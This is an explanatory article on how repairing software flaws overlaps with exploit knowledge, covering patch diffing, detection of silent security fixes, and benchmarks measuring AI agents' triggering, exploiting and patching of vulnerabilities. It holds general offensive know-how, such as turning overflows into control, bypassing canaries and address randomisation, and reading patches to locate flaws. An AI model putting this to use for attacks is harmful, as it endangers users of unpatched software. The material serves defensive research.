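# Why repairing vulnerable code yields exploit knowledge, and what that means for coding assistants

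## Vulnerabilities, patches and exploits

A coding assistant is an AI model that reads, writes, tests and repairs software. To repair a security flaw, it has to work out things that an attacker would also like to know. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, withdrew its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, three days after releasing it. The US government had put the model under export controls in a dispute about whether repairing vulnerable code counts as dangerous help. Users got the model back on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). One small program is enough to illustrate nearly all the terms needed to follow the dispute.

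### A program that does not check the length of a message

A program might copy each message it receives into a space in memory with room for 20 characters, without checking the message's length. Most messages are short and cause no problem, but the last four characters of a 24-character message would overwrite whatever the computer keeps next to that space.

Programmers call such a space a buffer. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that keeps a public list of software weaknesses, lists the mistake as *CWE-120*, "classic buffer overflow". It is an old mistake but still a common one. In the *Secure by Design Alert*, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) and the FBI class buffer overflows as "unforgivable defects", partly because manufacturers have long had well-documented ways to prevent them.

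The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that someone can use to make it do what its owner does not allow. Official definitions are often broader. NIST, the US standards institute, lists more than a dozen in its glossary entry *vulnerability*. Many cover weak procedures as well as weak code, and one is simply "the inability to withstand adversity". The definition in *Vulnerability* by CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws, is closer to what programmers usually mean: an unwanted feature that lets an attacker do things they otherwise could not. Not every bug is a vulnerability. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), an account of how the Chrome browser team handles flaws, distinguishes an annoying bug that freezes a window from a bug that someone can build an attack on.

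A *patch*, or fix, is a change to a program that removes a flaw. Here it might be a single line that compares the message's length with 20 before copying and refuses anything longer. In its entry, MITRE suggests replacing the copying function with one that takes a maximum length, but rates this only moderately effective because programmers still miscalculate lengths or are off by one.

A *proof of concept*, or PoC, is an input that triggers a vulnerability, usually causing a crash, without giving an attacker control. For the message program, any overlong message that crashes it is a PoC. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that a PoC shows that a bug is reproducible or reachable, but not that an attacker could do any harm with it. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI inside coding assistants.)

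An *exploit* is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to do something forbidden, such as run code or read secret files. For the message program, it would be a message whose surplus characters the sender has chosen so that the program carries out the sender's instructions. According to MITRE's entry, overflows from this kind of missing check generally cause crashes, and attackers can often use them to run their own code. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a large test of how well AI agents write exploits, describes a vulnerability as "not yet an attack" and exploitation as the work of turning it into one.

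### Who knows about the flaw, and when

The missing check is a *zero-day* as long as the maintainers of the message program do not know about it. Some analysts use the word more narrowly. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts a flaw as a zero-day only if someone maliciously exploited it before a patch was public, and reports 90 such cases in 2025. Under that definition, a flaw that a researcher discovers and privately reports never becomes a zero-day, so counts from different sources may not measure the same thing.

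Once the maintainers publish a fix, the flaw becomes an *n-day* (or one-day) on every machine that still runs the old version. The *patch gap* is the time between the fix becoming public and reaching users' machines. This gap matters because attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw by comparing the program before and after the change, which is called *patch diffing*.

The way maintainers publish a fix determines when the gap opens. Chrome's source code is largely open, so anyone watching the code repository can see a fix as soon as a developer adds it, before any user has the new version. In *The Chromium Chronicle #32*, Ressler (2023) warns Chrome's developers not to bother disguising a security fix in the code or its description, since attackers will see through it, and says the best defence is to ship quickly. Microsoft keeps the source code of Windows closed and posts most of its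 patched program files on one fixed day a month. Attackers and users get these files at the same time, so the gap is the time users take to install them.

Definitions also differ on when the gap closes. Ressler treats it as closed when the fixed version goes out to users. The later Chrome account adds that the new version has no effect until the user restarts the browser, and that this wait can be a significant part of the risk. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) found a median of 19 days between the public fix and the release containing it for 18 Firefox security patches. They call that fast by industry standards, and the figure doesn't include the wait for a restart.

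### The stages between a flaw and an attack

Exploiting a missing length check to steal a file takes a lot of work, and different parts of that work require different skills. Defenders routinely do some of it.

| Stage | In the message program | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the flaw | Finding the line that copies the message | Repairer and attacker |
| Understanding the cause | Seeing that nothing limits the length, and which messages reach that line | Repairer and attacker |
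| Triggering the flaw | Sending an overlong message and watching the program fail | Attacker, and any repairer who tests the fix against the flaw |
| Gaining control | Turning the failure into a hold over the program's memory or behaviour | Attacker; sometimes a defender judging how serious the flaw is |
| Getting past the defences | Overcoming the protections around the program | Attacker; sometimes a defender testing those protections |
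| Delivering the attack | Finding machines that run the old version, reaching them, escaping notice | Attacker alone |

A repairer can hardly avoid locating the flaw and understanding its cause, because a length check in the wrong place repairs nothing. For a flaw this simple, a competent programmer could add the check without triggering the failure with a long message, but in a program the size of a browser, maintainers want to see the failure for themselves. The Chrome team's automated system looks for a PoC in each incoming report, runs it on the affected operating system and browser version, and attaches details of the failure to help whoever writes the fix.

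Taking control of a program through a buffer overflow requires more knowledge than triggering the overflow. Surplus characters overwrite neighbouring data, and if they are arbitrary, they corrupt it and the program crashes. To gain control, an attacker has to know what lies next to the buffer and find something there worth changing, such as the record of where the program should go after its current task. The attacker then has to change it while leaving the rest intact enough for the program to keep running.

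Lee and Brumley (2026) write in *ExploitBench* that "exploitation is not a binary event". They grade AI agents on flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the JavaScript code in web pages, and split the work into 16 capabilities across five tiers. An agent first reaches the faulty code, then triggers the bug, then gains a limited ability to read and write inside a walled-off region of memory. The wall is a defence that the agent must get past before it can read and write across the whole process. At the top tier, the agent decides what the process executes. Against well-protected software, an attacker therefore alternates between gaining control and getting past defences.

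Wang and colleagues describe several of these defences. A stack canary is a secret value placed in front of the program's record of where to go next. An overflow that reaches that record overwrites the canary first, so the program can detect it. Address randomisation puts code and data in unpredictable places in memory each time the program runs, so an attacker cannot know in advance where they are. A sandbox limits what the program can reach, so an attacker who takes control of it does not automatically control the whole machine. MITRE's entry notes that canaries catch only certain kinds of overflow, and that the program usually shuts down when one is caught, which is all some attackers want. Randomisation fails if a second bug discloses the addresses. These defences make an attack take longer, but none of them removes the flaw, so the program still needs its length check.

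*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in difficulty. In November 2026, the best AI agent tested triggered the target flaw in 88% of tasks and completed an exploit in 20%.

Nobody needs an exploit to write the length check, but defenders sometimes write exploits for other reasons. According to Wang and colleagues, an exploit helps establish how severe a flaw is, which patches should come first and whether a protection works. The table therefore does not reserve control and defences for attackers.

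Nothing in repairing a vulnerability corresponds to delivering an exploit. Xiao and colleagues point out that finding targets, getting the exploit to them and evading detection all take an attacker time and money. They add that writing the exploit has historically been the bottleneck, because few people had the expertise to reconstruct a flaw from a patch.

The rows do not represent equal shares of an attacker's work, so a repairer who completes half of them has not necessarily done half the work. How much weight each row deserves is open to argument. Xiao and colleagues call the PoC one of the hardest steps towards an exploit, since it proves that its maker has found the bug, understands what triggers it and can trigger it on demand. Cheng and colleagues say that a PoC shows only that a bug is reproducible or reachable. The difference in emphasis is somewhat surprising because both pieces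 come from Anthropic, appeared less than three weeks apart and share several authors. The two claims can both be true, since a PoC may take most of the thinking and still do no harm by itself. Anyone deciding whether an AI model should produce PoCs will rely on one of these facts or the other.

### What a coding assistant does when asked to repair code

In the simplest arrangement, a user pastes code into a chat and the model returns a corrected version. The model cannot run anything, so the user has to test the correction. Many current assistants are *agents*, in which software around the model gives it tools and the model selects the next tool based on what the last one returned.

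Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the manual for one widely used coding assistant, describes a loop of three phases: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The assistant repeats this loop as it fixes a bug. If asked to fix failing tests, it might run them, read the error messages, find and read the relevant files, edit the code and run the tests again. It can access the whole project, including its recent change history, and run any command the user could run from the same terminal. The user can interrupt at any point, and can choose whether the assistant must ask before editing files.

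Suppose the user gives the assistant the message program and asks for a repair. The assistant searches for the code that handles messages, reads it along with the files that call it, and finds a copy operation with no length limit. It adds a length check, then writes a test that sends 24 characters and passes only if the program refuses them. The test confirms that the repaired program works, but it may also crash the old version, in which case it is effectively a PoC.

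Large software makers have partly automated this work. At Google, one AI agent proposes several candidate fixes for a Chrome vulnerability, and a second criticises them and picks the most suitable. The two go back and forth, as in a human code review. Other agents write tests for the systems Chrome runs on, and a human developer reviews the result. Language models now draft candidate fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities. Versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined, though AI tools had also been finding far more bugs.

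Defenders want more than a patch from such a tool. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, quotes Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had asked to review the findings behind the June dispute. She argues that defenders must be able to ask an AI for the fix, an explanation of why it matters and tests that confirm it works. The explanation describes the cause of the flaw in plain words, and good tests trigger the flaw.

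## What a security fix reveals

Patch diffing can show outsiders what was wrong with a program even if nobody has described the flaw.

### The difference between the old program and the new one

A correct fix changes how the program behaves on every input that used to cause harm, and a careful one also leaves its behavior on other inputs unchanged, because users want the rest of the program to keep working.

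A complete security fix changes how a program handles every dangerous input. If the fix changes nothing else, the inputs that the old and new versions treat differently are exactly the dangerous ones, so anyone who can work out exactly how the program's behavior changed knows which inputs were dangerous.

Suppose a program accepts messages of any length, and the maintainers release a new version whose only change is a rule that refuses messages longer than 64 bytes (a byte holds about one character of English text). Even if the maintainers never mention security, a reader can learn which part of the program mishandled messages from the position of the rule, and what condition triggered the flaw from the number 64.

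Real fixes are often nearly as narrow. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), a blog post by a practitioner who compared patches for a living, says that software makers are cautious and change as little as they can to fix a bug, which makes the relevant difference easy to find. PentesterLab (2026), which trains security testers, adds that maintainers want fixes that are easy to review and to carry over to older versions. Small, clean patches meet both goals, but they also reveal the flaw most precisely.

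However, a fix can change code in one place to prevent a failure in another. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues, 2026) cites a fix in the Heimdal project. The maintainers corrected a check in one function, which prevented a failure in another function that they did not change. A reader of that fix still has to trace where the bad value went.

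### Clues around the code

The material that usually accompanies a code change can also leak details of a private bug. Mozilla's *Fixing Security Bugs*, a guide for Firefox developers, lists several places where this can happen, including code comments, test cases, chat channels and the commit message, which is the note a developer attaches to each change. The guide warns against using words such as "exploitable" and against naming the colleague who approves security fixes, since that name alone marks the change as a security fix.

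Tests can reveal the most about a flaw. Developers add regression tests to keep old bugs from returning, and a test for a security flaw often doubles as a proof of concept. Mozilla used to withhold such tests until at least four weeks after the fix was released. Mozilla's guide now says that AI tools have often made this precaution not worth a developer's time, and recommends it only for flaws that are unusually hard to trigger or to work out from the patch. Outsiders do watch changes to Firefox to identify security patches, according to Mozilla's *Security Bug Life Cycle*, and Mozilla has documented cases.

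A severity rating helps a reader choose which fixes to study. An advisory, the public notice about a flaw, adds more information. Microsoft's advisories give the type of bug, its severity and an estimate of how likely it is to be exploited. In their Firefox experiment, Xiao and colleagues gave the models the code change, the name of the affected component and the severity rating, but withheld the regression test, the advisory and the input the original reporter had used to reproduce the bug.

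A hint about a flaw is sometimes enough for others to work out how to exploit it. PentesterLab describes two cases from July 2026, one in the Fastjson library and one in WordPress, where other people built working exploits before the discoverers had published their accounts. In the Fastjson case, a public mention of the flaw prompted them to start looking.

Many commit messages, on the other hand, contain very little information about the vulnerability. For *On the Informativeness of Security Commit Messages*, Islam (2026) used software to search 50,673 security-fix messages for six kinds of information, such as an identifier for the vulnerability, its severity or a word like "injection". On the code-hosting site GitHub, 59% of the messages rated poor or very poor, against 22% on other hosts. No message contained all six kinds. The study does not establish how much of this is due to secrecy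 and how much to habit.

Islam criticizes this silence because defenders use the messages to decide which fixes to install first, and advises developers not to hide the nature of a vulnerability. Mozilla tells its developers to hide this information until users have the fix. The two recommendations are hard to reconcile because a public message reaches administrators and attackers at the same time.

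### What the fix leaves out

Someone who has read the 64-byte rule still doesn't know whether a stranger can send the program a message. Perhaps another component already cuts every message to 50 bytes. The rule also doesn't show whether an overlong message merely crashes the program or could give an attacker control, or how to get past a sandbox or other defences around the program.

An audit by Loose and colleagues shows how much this missing context matters. Two security experts examined 200 changes from existing research collections, and a third settled their disagreements. Some of the changes were labelled "vulnerability fix" but had no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. About two-thirds of these contained something that looked relevant to security, but only 29% repaired a flaw that an attacker could plausibly have exploited. For fixes with a CVE entry, the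 labels were right 91% of the time. One mislabelled change enlarged an operation that cleared too little memory, but the program overwrote all of that memory before every use, so the mistake had never mattered. The experts spent most of their time recovering context of this kind.

A 2008 Errata Security post describes the same problem from the attacker's side, based on one practitioner's experience. The hardest part of writing an exploit was constructing a file or network message of the right form to reach the faulty function. Ready-made tools for gaining control worked about half the time, by the author's estimate, and otherwise that step could take several days. The exploit then needed adjusting for each version of the target. The post responded to a research paper that had automated the search for inputs that trigger the flaw, which the author considered the quickest step.

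### Fixes that give away less, or more

If the maintainers of the message program removed messaging altogether, users would lose the feature, and the old and new versions would differ on every message. D would be far larger than B, so a reader would learn only that the flaw had been somewhere in the feature.

A broad rewrite hides the flaw in a different way, by changing so much of the program's text that nobody can pick out the important line at a glance. The two versions may still behave differently only on the dangerous inputs, so D is just as small and the information is still there, but it takes more work to extract. A rewrite is also harder to review and can introduce new bugs, so it is an awkward choice for an urgent flaw. PentesterLab suggests two milder options. Maintainers could remove a general ability that attackers build on, instead of correcting one faulty line, or they could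 reorganise the code in an earlier release so that the security release contains less to study.

An incomplete fix leaves some dangerous inputs unblocked, and the published change shows readers what kind of mistake to look for. If a program copies messages in two places and the maintainers add a length check to only one, anyone who reads the fix has reason to check the other.

*AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) describes a similar case in Linux from spring 2026. When a flaw called Copy Fail became public, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim saw that the fixes were insufficient and shared a further patch the same day. As is customary among Linux network developers, Kim explained the security impact only to a closed list of engineers and made the repair publicly, without comment. Someone else noticed the change, worked out its security impact and made that public. Another researcher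 had independently reported the same remaining flaw nine hours after Kim did.

A description of a faulty pattern can lead people to other bugs, just as an incomplete fix can. Mozilla's *Security Bug Approval Process* warns that AI is very good at using such descriptions to find new bugs. The document asks developers to keep discussion of wider problems out of bug reports filed by outsiders.

### Patch diffing without source code

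When the source code is public, patch diffing starts with an ordinary text comparison. Standard tools list the changed lines, and the names of functions and data help readers understand them.

Microsoft ships Windows as machine instructions compiled from source code. Compilation strips out most names, data types and structure, which is why Xiao and colleagues call the Windows half of their work substantially harder than the Firefox half. A small edit to the source can also greatly change the layout of the compiled program, so an exact comparison of the versions before and after a fix turns up many irrelevant differences. According to Errata Security, analysts used tools such as BinDiff, which matches the two versions by their logic instead of their exact contents, but they still needed experience to pick out the relevant changes quickly.

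Patch diffing became common because other sources of information became scarce. According to Errata Security, people who found flaws used to publish everything, often including a proof of concept. This angered users, who were attacked before they could install a patch, and the industry turned against full disclosure. Analysts who still wanted the details began getting them from the patches.

The post's example is the Windows flaw behind Blaster, a worm that spread in 2003. Last Stage of Delirium, the group that discovered the flaw, considered it so serious that they refused to release any details. The post's author was on a team writing detection rules for an intrusion-prevention product, and the team needed to know how the flaw worked to write a rule for attacks on it. They compared the patch with the previous version of Windows, a technique called patch diffing, then built their own proof-of-concept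 exploit and derived the rule from that. Defenders were therefore among the early users of the technique.

By 2008, many security companies routinely analysed patches, and so did criminal groups. One author expected that somebody would probably have a working exploit for a major new flaw within 24 hours of the patch. Microsoft released its patches on the second Tuesday of each month, and analysis followed the next day. *Patch Wednesday*, an account of such analysis by the internet infrastructure company Akamai, describes language models as struggling with closed-source software. Xiao and colleagues' Windows exploits of June 2026 have made that judgement out of date.

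Some critics in 2008 thought Microsoft should make its patches harder to compare with the unpatched code. Errata Security was doubtful because users already complained that patches arrived late and full of bugs, and disguising the changes would make both problems worse. Analysts could also easily write tools to undo the simpler disguises. Errata Security still thought the idea was worth considering for a few critical flaws.

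Open-source projects have tried to disguise security fixes. PentesterLab recalls fixes buried among renamed variables, formatting changes and code moved for no good reason. Mozilla's guide still suggests that developers who have to test a security patch on its public servers combine it with other work in the same area or present it as a performance improvement.

Mozilla no longer relies on such disguises. Its approval document says that obfuscation used to be effective, but that AI tools can now work out from the fix what causes most flaws and how to trigger them. Mozilla now protects users mainly by shipping fixes as fast as possible. Most Firefox security fixes no longer need special approval. The main exception is fixes for flaws that let an attacker escape from the restricted process that handles web pages into the browser's main process.

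PentesterLab agrees that padding a fix with other changes no longer works, because a language model can read two thousand changed lines as easily as twenty. It thinks a misleading explanation of why the code changed might still help. It has tested neither claim. Mozilla's policy is a judgement from experience, though that judgement led Mozilla to drop its own precautions.

### Finding fixes that nobody announced

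A reader can study a security fix only after finding it among a project's other changes. For years the Linux kernel developers relied on this being difficult. They made security fixes quietly, with an innocuous message and no advisory, on the principle that a security bug is a bug like any other. Linux creator Linus Torvalds told a conference that "most of the time, nobody would figure out what happened". The article *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* quotes him adding that a recent fix had prompted a blog post about its implications within three hours.

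Silent fixes also leave defenders unaware of the vulnerabilities. Loose and colleagues cite earlier research in which advisories appeared a median of 25 days after the patch, and many fixes never get an advisory. In a 2025 talk at the security conference BSidesSF, *using ai to discover silently patch vulnerabilities in open source*, the speakers described using language models to monitor the public change logs of popular projects. They found more than 600 vulnerabilities, a quarter of them of high or critical severity, and most had never been reported.

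Researchers have built many detectors for such fixes, mostly with defenders in mind. Loose and colleagues ran the strictest test so far, training 270 models on 20 combined collections of more than 180,000 changes. They scored the models by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of fixes a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. CodeBERT, a widely used model, scored 0.88 with the commit message and the code, 0.86 with the message alone and 0.64 with the code alone. On projects it had not seen in training, its code-only score fell to 0.53. The high scores with messages are partly circular, because the people who built several of the collections found fixes by searching messages for security terms, which silent fixes lack.

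When the researchers then limited each detector's false alarms to 0.5% of ordinary changes, every model they had trained on code alone missed at least 80% of the security fixes.

That strict a limit makes sense because ordinary changes vastly outnumber security fixes. One Java collection contains 1,436 security fixes and about 840,000 other changes. A detector that caught 20% of the fixes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the other changes would catch 287 fixes and raise about 4,200 false alarms, or nearly 15 for every fix it caught.

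*Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Identification on Data in the Wild* (Irsan, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used that collection and also found that a detector trained on publicly reported flaws scored an F1 of 0.91 on other reported flaws but only 0.09 on fixes that nobody had reported. With training on a much larger collection in many programming languages, the drop was smaller, from 0.71 to 0.44. General-purpose language models did poorly without special training. The best scored 0.54, compared with 0.49 for random guessing, and GPT-4.1 recognised only 6% of the fixes. The prompt may partly explain these results, because it asked whether the model detected a vulnerability, not whether the change repaired one.

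Asking the right question helped, but detection remained unreliable. In *From LLMs to Agents* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an agent built on GPT-4o was right in 86% of the cases it flagged as security fixes. Its overall accuracy was only 57%, and its scores imply that it caught roughly two fixes in five. It also flagged 14% of ordinary changes, enough for false alarms to far outnumber real fixes in a busy project. An older detector called PatchFinder reached 75% accuracy but flagged 46% of ordinary changes.

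Nearly all of these models are weaker than the best available in late 2026, and newer ones are hard to test on old fixes. When Loose and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.7, it repeatedly recognised fixes from the code alone and gave the correct catalogue numbers, apparently from memory, so a high score would have been little evidence that it could spot a new fix.

Evidence on recent models is therefore informal. jefftk showed three of them the commit that had revealed the remaining Copy Fail flaw. Given the full commit, including its message, all three identified it as a security fix. Given only the code, one rated a security fix as certain, one as likely and one as unlikely. The test ran each model once and included no ordinary commits for comparison.

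*Negative-Days with Vulnerability Spoiler Alert* describes a monitor that a security researcher ran on and off for three months in 2026, covering ten open-source projects. Of its 152 findings, 47 matched published CVE entries and 41 were false alarms. An AI agent judged the other 64 to be real, which is weaker confirmation than a CVE match. The monitor flagged 35 of the flaws before their CVE entries appeared, by two days on average and nearly 27 days at most. It reads commit messages as well as code, and most of its false alarms came from changes with uninformative messages. The paper doesn't report how many fixes the monitor missed, so these figures do not contradict the low detection rates in the academic tests.

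Missed fixes matter much more to a defender than to an attacker, because a company that relies on a detector to decide what to install needs it to catch nearly every fix, while an attacker can use whichever ones turn up. jefftk argues that searching code changes for fixes is also becoming more rewarding for attackers, because so many security fixes are now coming out that they make up a larger share of those changes.

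## Why testing a repair calls for triggering the flaw

Whoever writes a security fix has to show that it works. Other developers can read the new code and wrongly conclude that it is correct, so they usually also want to see a proof of concept, an input that breaks the old program but not the new one.

### The find, fix and test loop

Someone repairing the message program sends a 24-character message, watches the program crash, adds the length check and sends the same message again. If the program still crashes, they go back to the code. If it rejects the message, they run the project's ordinary tests to confirm that short messages still get through.

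The crash before the fix matters as much as the refusal after it, because a message that never harmed the old program can't show that the new one is better. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a prototype that finds and repairs flaws, and adds one more run in which the prototype removes the patch and checks that the failure returns. If it does, the patch very likely had stopped it. All 23 of the prototype's patches passed, though 12 of the 23 flaws came from exercises rather than independent software.

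If a patch stops a program from building, the program can't crash, so a script that checks only for crashes would count the patch as a repair. To avoid this, *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) records each run as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive, and gives a patch no credit for an inconclusive run.

Projects often already have suitable tests for ordinary bugs. *SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025), a survey, says security fixes are harder to test this way because doing so requires an exploit, and few are available. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which only 4.2% of 75,807 catalogued vulnerabilities had public exploit code within a year. Repairers therefore often have to make the trigger themselves, which is why Katie Moussouris could use this loop as an argument in the June dispute.

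The loop covers the first three stages of an attack, which are locating, understanding and triggering the flaw. For memory errors, testers can stop there because a tool called a sanitizer adds checks to a test version of the program and reports the first misuse of memory. In the message program, it would report an error at the 21st character. Turning the PoC into an exploit would still require learning what lies next to the buffer, choosing what to overwrite and getting past a canary, none of which the tester has to do.

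### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of automated repair so far was a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most modelled on old real ones.

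The contest's term for a PoC was "proof of vulnerability". According to AIxCC's *ASC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024), teams in the semifinal had to attach an identifier to every patch, and the scoring server issued that identifier only after accepting the team's own proof. The organisers dropped this requirement after the semifinal because it held back systems that were good at patching but poor at finding flaws.

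In the final, a patch could score without a proof from the same team. Under AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a patch earned up to 6 points and a proof up to 2, and both values fell by up to half over the time allowed. A team that correctly paired a proof with its patch got a bonus of half their combined value. A team could therefore earn up to 12 points for a flaw it both proved and patched, and up to 6 for one it only patched.

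The new rule let a repairer do without a trigger only because other people supplied triggers for the judges to test patches with. A patch counted only if it stopped every known trigger for that flaw, including those from rival teams and from the people who had planted the flaw. *AIxCC finals* (2025), by the runner-up, Trail of Bits, notes that a team could use its triggers to defeat competitors' patches.

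Together, the finalists triggered 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The page describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but it is a share of all 63. The finalists patched 80% of the 54 they found. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams triggered 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

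The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with patches for 11. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the award slides by programme manager Carney, shows that three of those patches came without a proof. In their later study, Zhang, Park and colleagues counted 25 such flaws, 12 of them patched.

Three finalists were willing to submit patches without a proof, but they treated this as risky. One waited at least 45 minutes before submitting such a patch, and another held its patches until half an hour before the deadline. Two of the three had the lowest patch accuracy that the study discusses, at 32% and 23%, compared with 84% for the winner. The missing proofs may not explain this, because the study traces most of the errors to bursts of invalid submissions on one or two challenges.

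Triggers also helped the systems write patches. A crash report usually shows which function failed and the chain of calls leading to it, and every finalist gave such reports to its language models. Seven of the Java flaws were not patched by any finalist. Four of these were infinite loops, where the program hangs and the report contains little information about the cause.

However, triggering a flaw doesn't require understanding it. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs until something breaks, triggered 34 of the 63 planted flaws without any language model. Xiao and colleagues' view that a PoC proves its maker understands the bug therefore applies better to an AI model working from a patch than to a fuzzer.

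### Triggering, exploiting and patching side by side

SEC-bench tests PoC creation and patching on the same 200 catalogued flaws in C and C++ programs. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) scores detection, exploitation and patching on the same 25 real systems, using 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests only PoC creation, but on harder targets, with 344 flaws in two browser engines and the Linux kernel.

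| Test | Agent | Triggered or exploited the flaw | Patched the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench, all 200 flaws | OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.0% (PoC) | 34.0% |
| SEC-bench, 80 flaws | SWE-agent with o3-mini | 10.0% (PoC) | 31.2% |
| SEC-bench, 80 flaws | SWE-agent with GPT-4o | 3.8% (PoC) | 26.2% |
| BountyBench | Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5% (exploit) | 87.5% |
| BountyBench | Codex CLI with o3 | 47.5% (exploit) | 90% |
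| BountyBench | Codex CLI with o4-mini | 32.5% (exploit) | 90% |
| AI Cyber Challenge final | Seven teams combined | 86% (PoC) | 68% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 58% (PoC) | Not tested |

On SEC-bench and BountyBench, every agent in the table patched more flaws than it triggered or exploited. But patching was easier to start on SEC-bench because its task definition gives the patching agent a working PoC. Its test for patches was also lenient, since a patch passed if the program compiled and that one PoC no longer set off the sanitizer. BountyBench gives the patching agent a description of the flaw but no exploit, and accepts a patch if the system's own checks still pass and one prepared exploit fails.

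In the AI Cyber Challenge, the order was reversed. The systems started with no description of the planted flaws and mostly wrote patches for flaws they had already triggered. Their patches were tested against other teams' proofs as well as their own. These results don't give a fixed ratio between the difficulty of repair and that of attack, because the ratio depends heavily on what the repairer starts with and how strictly the patch is checked.

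BountyBench also shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet seemed better at patching flaws than exploiting them partly because of its editing tools. It exploited 57.5% of the flaws and patched 87.5% when it ran inside Claude Code, which has special tools for editing code. Inside the researchers' own agent, which could only type commands into a terminal, it exploited 67.5%, and no agent of that kind patched more than 60%.

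On BountyBench, finding a flaw unaided was much harder than exploiting or patching one. The best agent found the flaw in 12.5% of cases, even with three attempts.

All of these paired scores come from models released by mid-2025, and models have since become much better at triggering flaws. SEC-bench Pro withholds the PoC and the location of the root cause, and allows 90 minutes per flaw. GPT-5.5 still triggered 77% of the Linux flaws, 48% of those in Chrome's V8 engine and 44% of those in Firefox's engine.

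### Patches that pass the crash test and are still wrong

An agent can stop a crash without repairing the flaw that causes it. For example, some programs crash because they free the same piece of memory twice. Deleting every instruction that frees memory would stop the crash, but the program would then use more and more memory. The AIxCC contest gives this as an example of a patch that hides a flaw instead of fixing it, and barred such patches. Researchers call a patch "plausible" if it stops the known trigger from working and passes the functional tests. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the contest's organisers also checked patches by hand, because a plausible patch may still be wrong.

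Plausible patches are often wrong. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran two reference agents on the planted flaws, then had two experts check every patch that built, stopped the proof and passed the functional tests. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from a simpler agent (46%). Some patches put an arbitrary limit on a loop that should have ended by itself. One stopped a crash in an image library but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Even the more accurate finalists got 16–21% of their patches wrong.

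A patch can also pass every replayed test while the defect remains reachable by another path, as *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) warns. Iranmanesh and colleagues measured how often this happens. In their system, one agent writes a PoC, a second writes a patch that blocks it, and the first then attacks the patched program. They ran it on 101 catalogued flaws in C, C++ and Java projects, using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

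In 41% of runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had already blocked the original PoC. The rate of distinct attacks may be somewhat lower, because the system rejected exact repeats of earlier attacks but did not check for variations on them.

The researchers also tested the finished patches on attack inputs that neither agent had seen. Patches written in a single pass, without any PoC, blocked 78.1% of the inputs that the official fix blocks. Patches from the full loop blocked 84.7%, and the average cost per flaw rose from $0.45 to $2.09.

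Most of the improvement came from attacking the patch again. Having one PoC before patching added 2.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, and the repeated attacks added another 3.8. The comparison may understate the benefit of the initial PoC, because three flaws for which the system delivered no acceptable patch counted against it. Still, a repairer who wants a thorough fix has reason to keep looking for ways around the patch, as an attacker would.

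People make incomplete fixes too. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites an earlier study in which about 7% of security patches did not fully fix the flaw and about 5% introduced a new one. Iranmanesh and colleagues found apparent gaps in the official fixes for 40 of their 101 flaws. Maintainers later closed 14 such gaps, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix.

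Ordinary bug fixes have a similar problem. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an experiment in which 68 of 877 patches that had passed a popular coding benchmark failed when researchers ran all of the developers' tests. The researchers also compared each patched program's behaviour with the official version's and flagged 260 patches as suspicious. Reviewers examined 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. A security reviewer has at least one known requirement to check, which is that a stranger must not be able to crash the program.

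### Repairs that need no trigger

Repairing a flaw doesn't always require knowing how to exploit it. The single-pass patches in Iranmanesh and colleagues' experiment are the clearest example. For 65 of the 101 flaws, the agent blocked every unseen input that the official fix blocks, without ever having a PoC. But it received a report that named the type of weakness and the relevant places in the code, so someone else had already done much of the work of locating and explaining the flaw.

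Copying an existing fix to an older version of the same program needs even less. In *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026), tools did this without a PoC or any feedback from building or testing the result. The best one produced a patch that blocked the PoC and passed the developers' test in 36 of 45 cases. The benchmark includes only cases with a working PoC and a runnable test, so the result may not carry over to cases that lack either.

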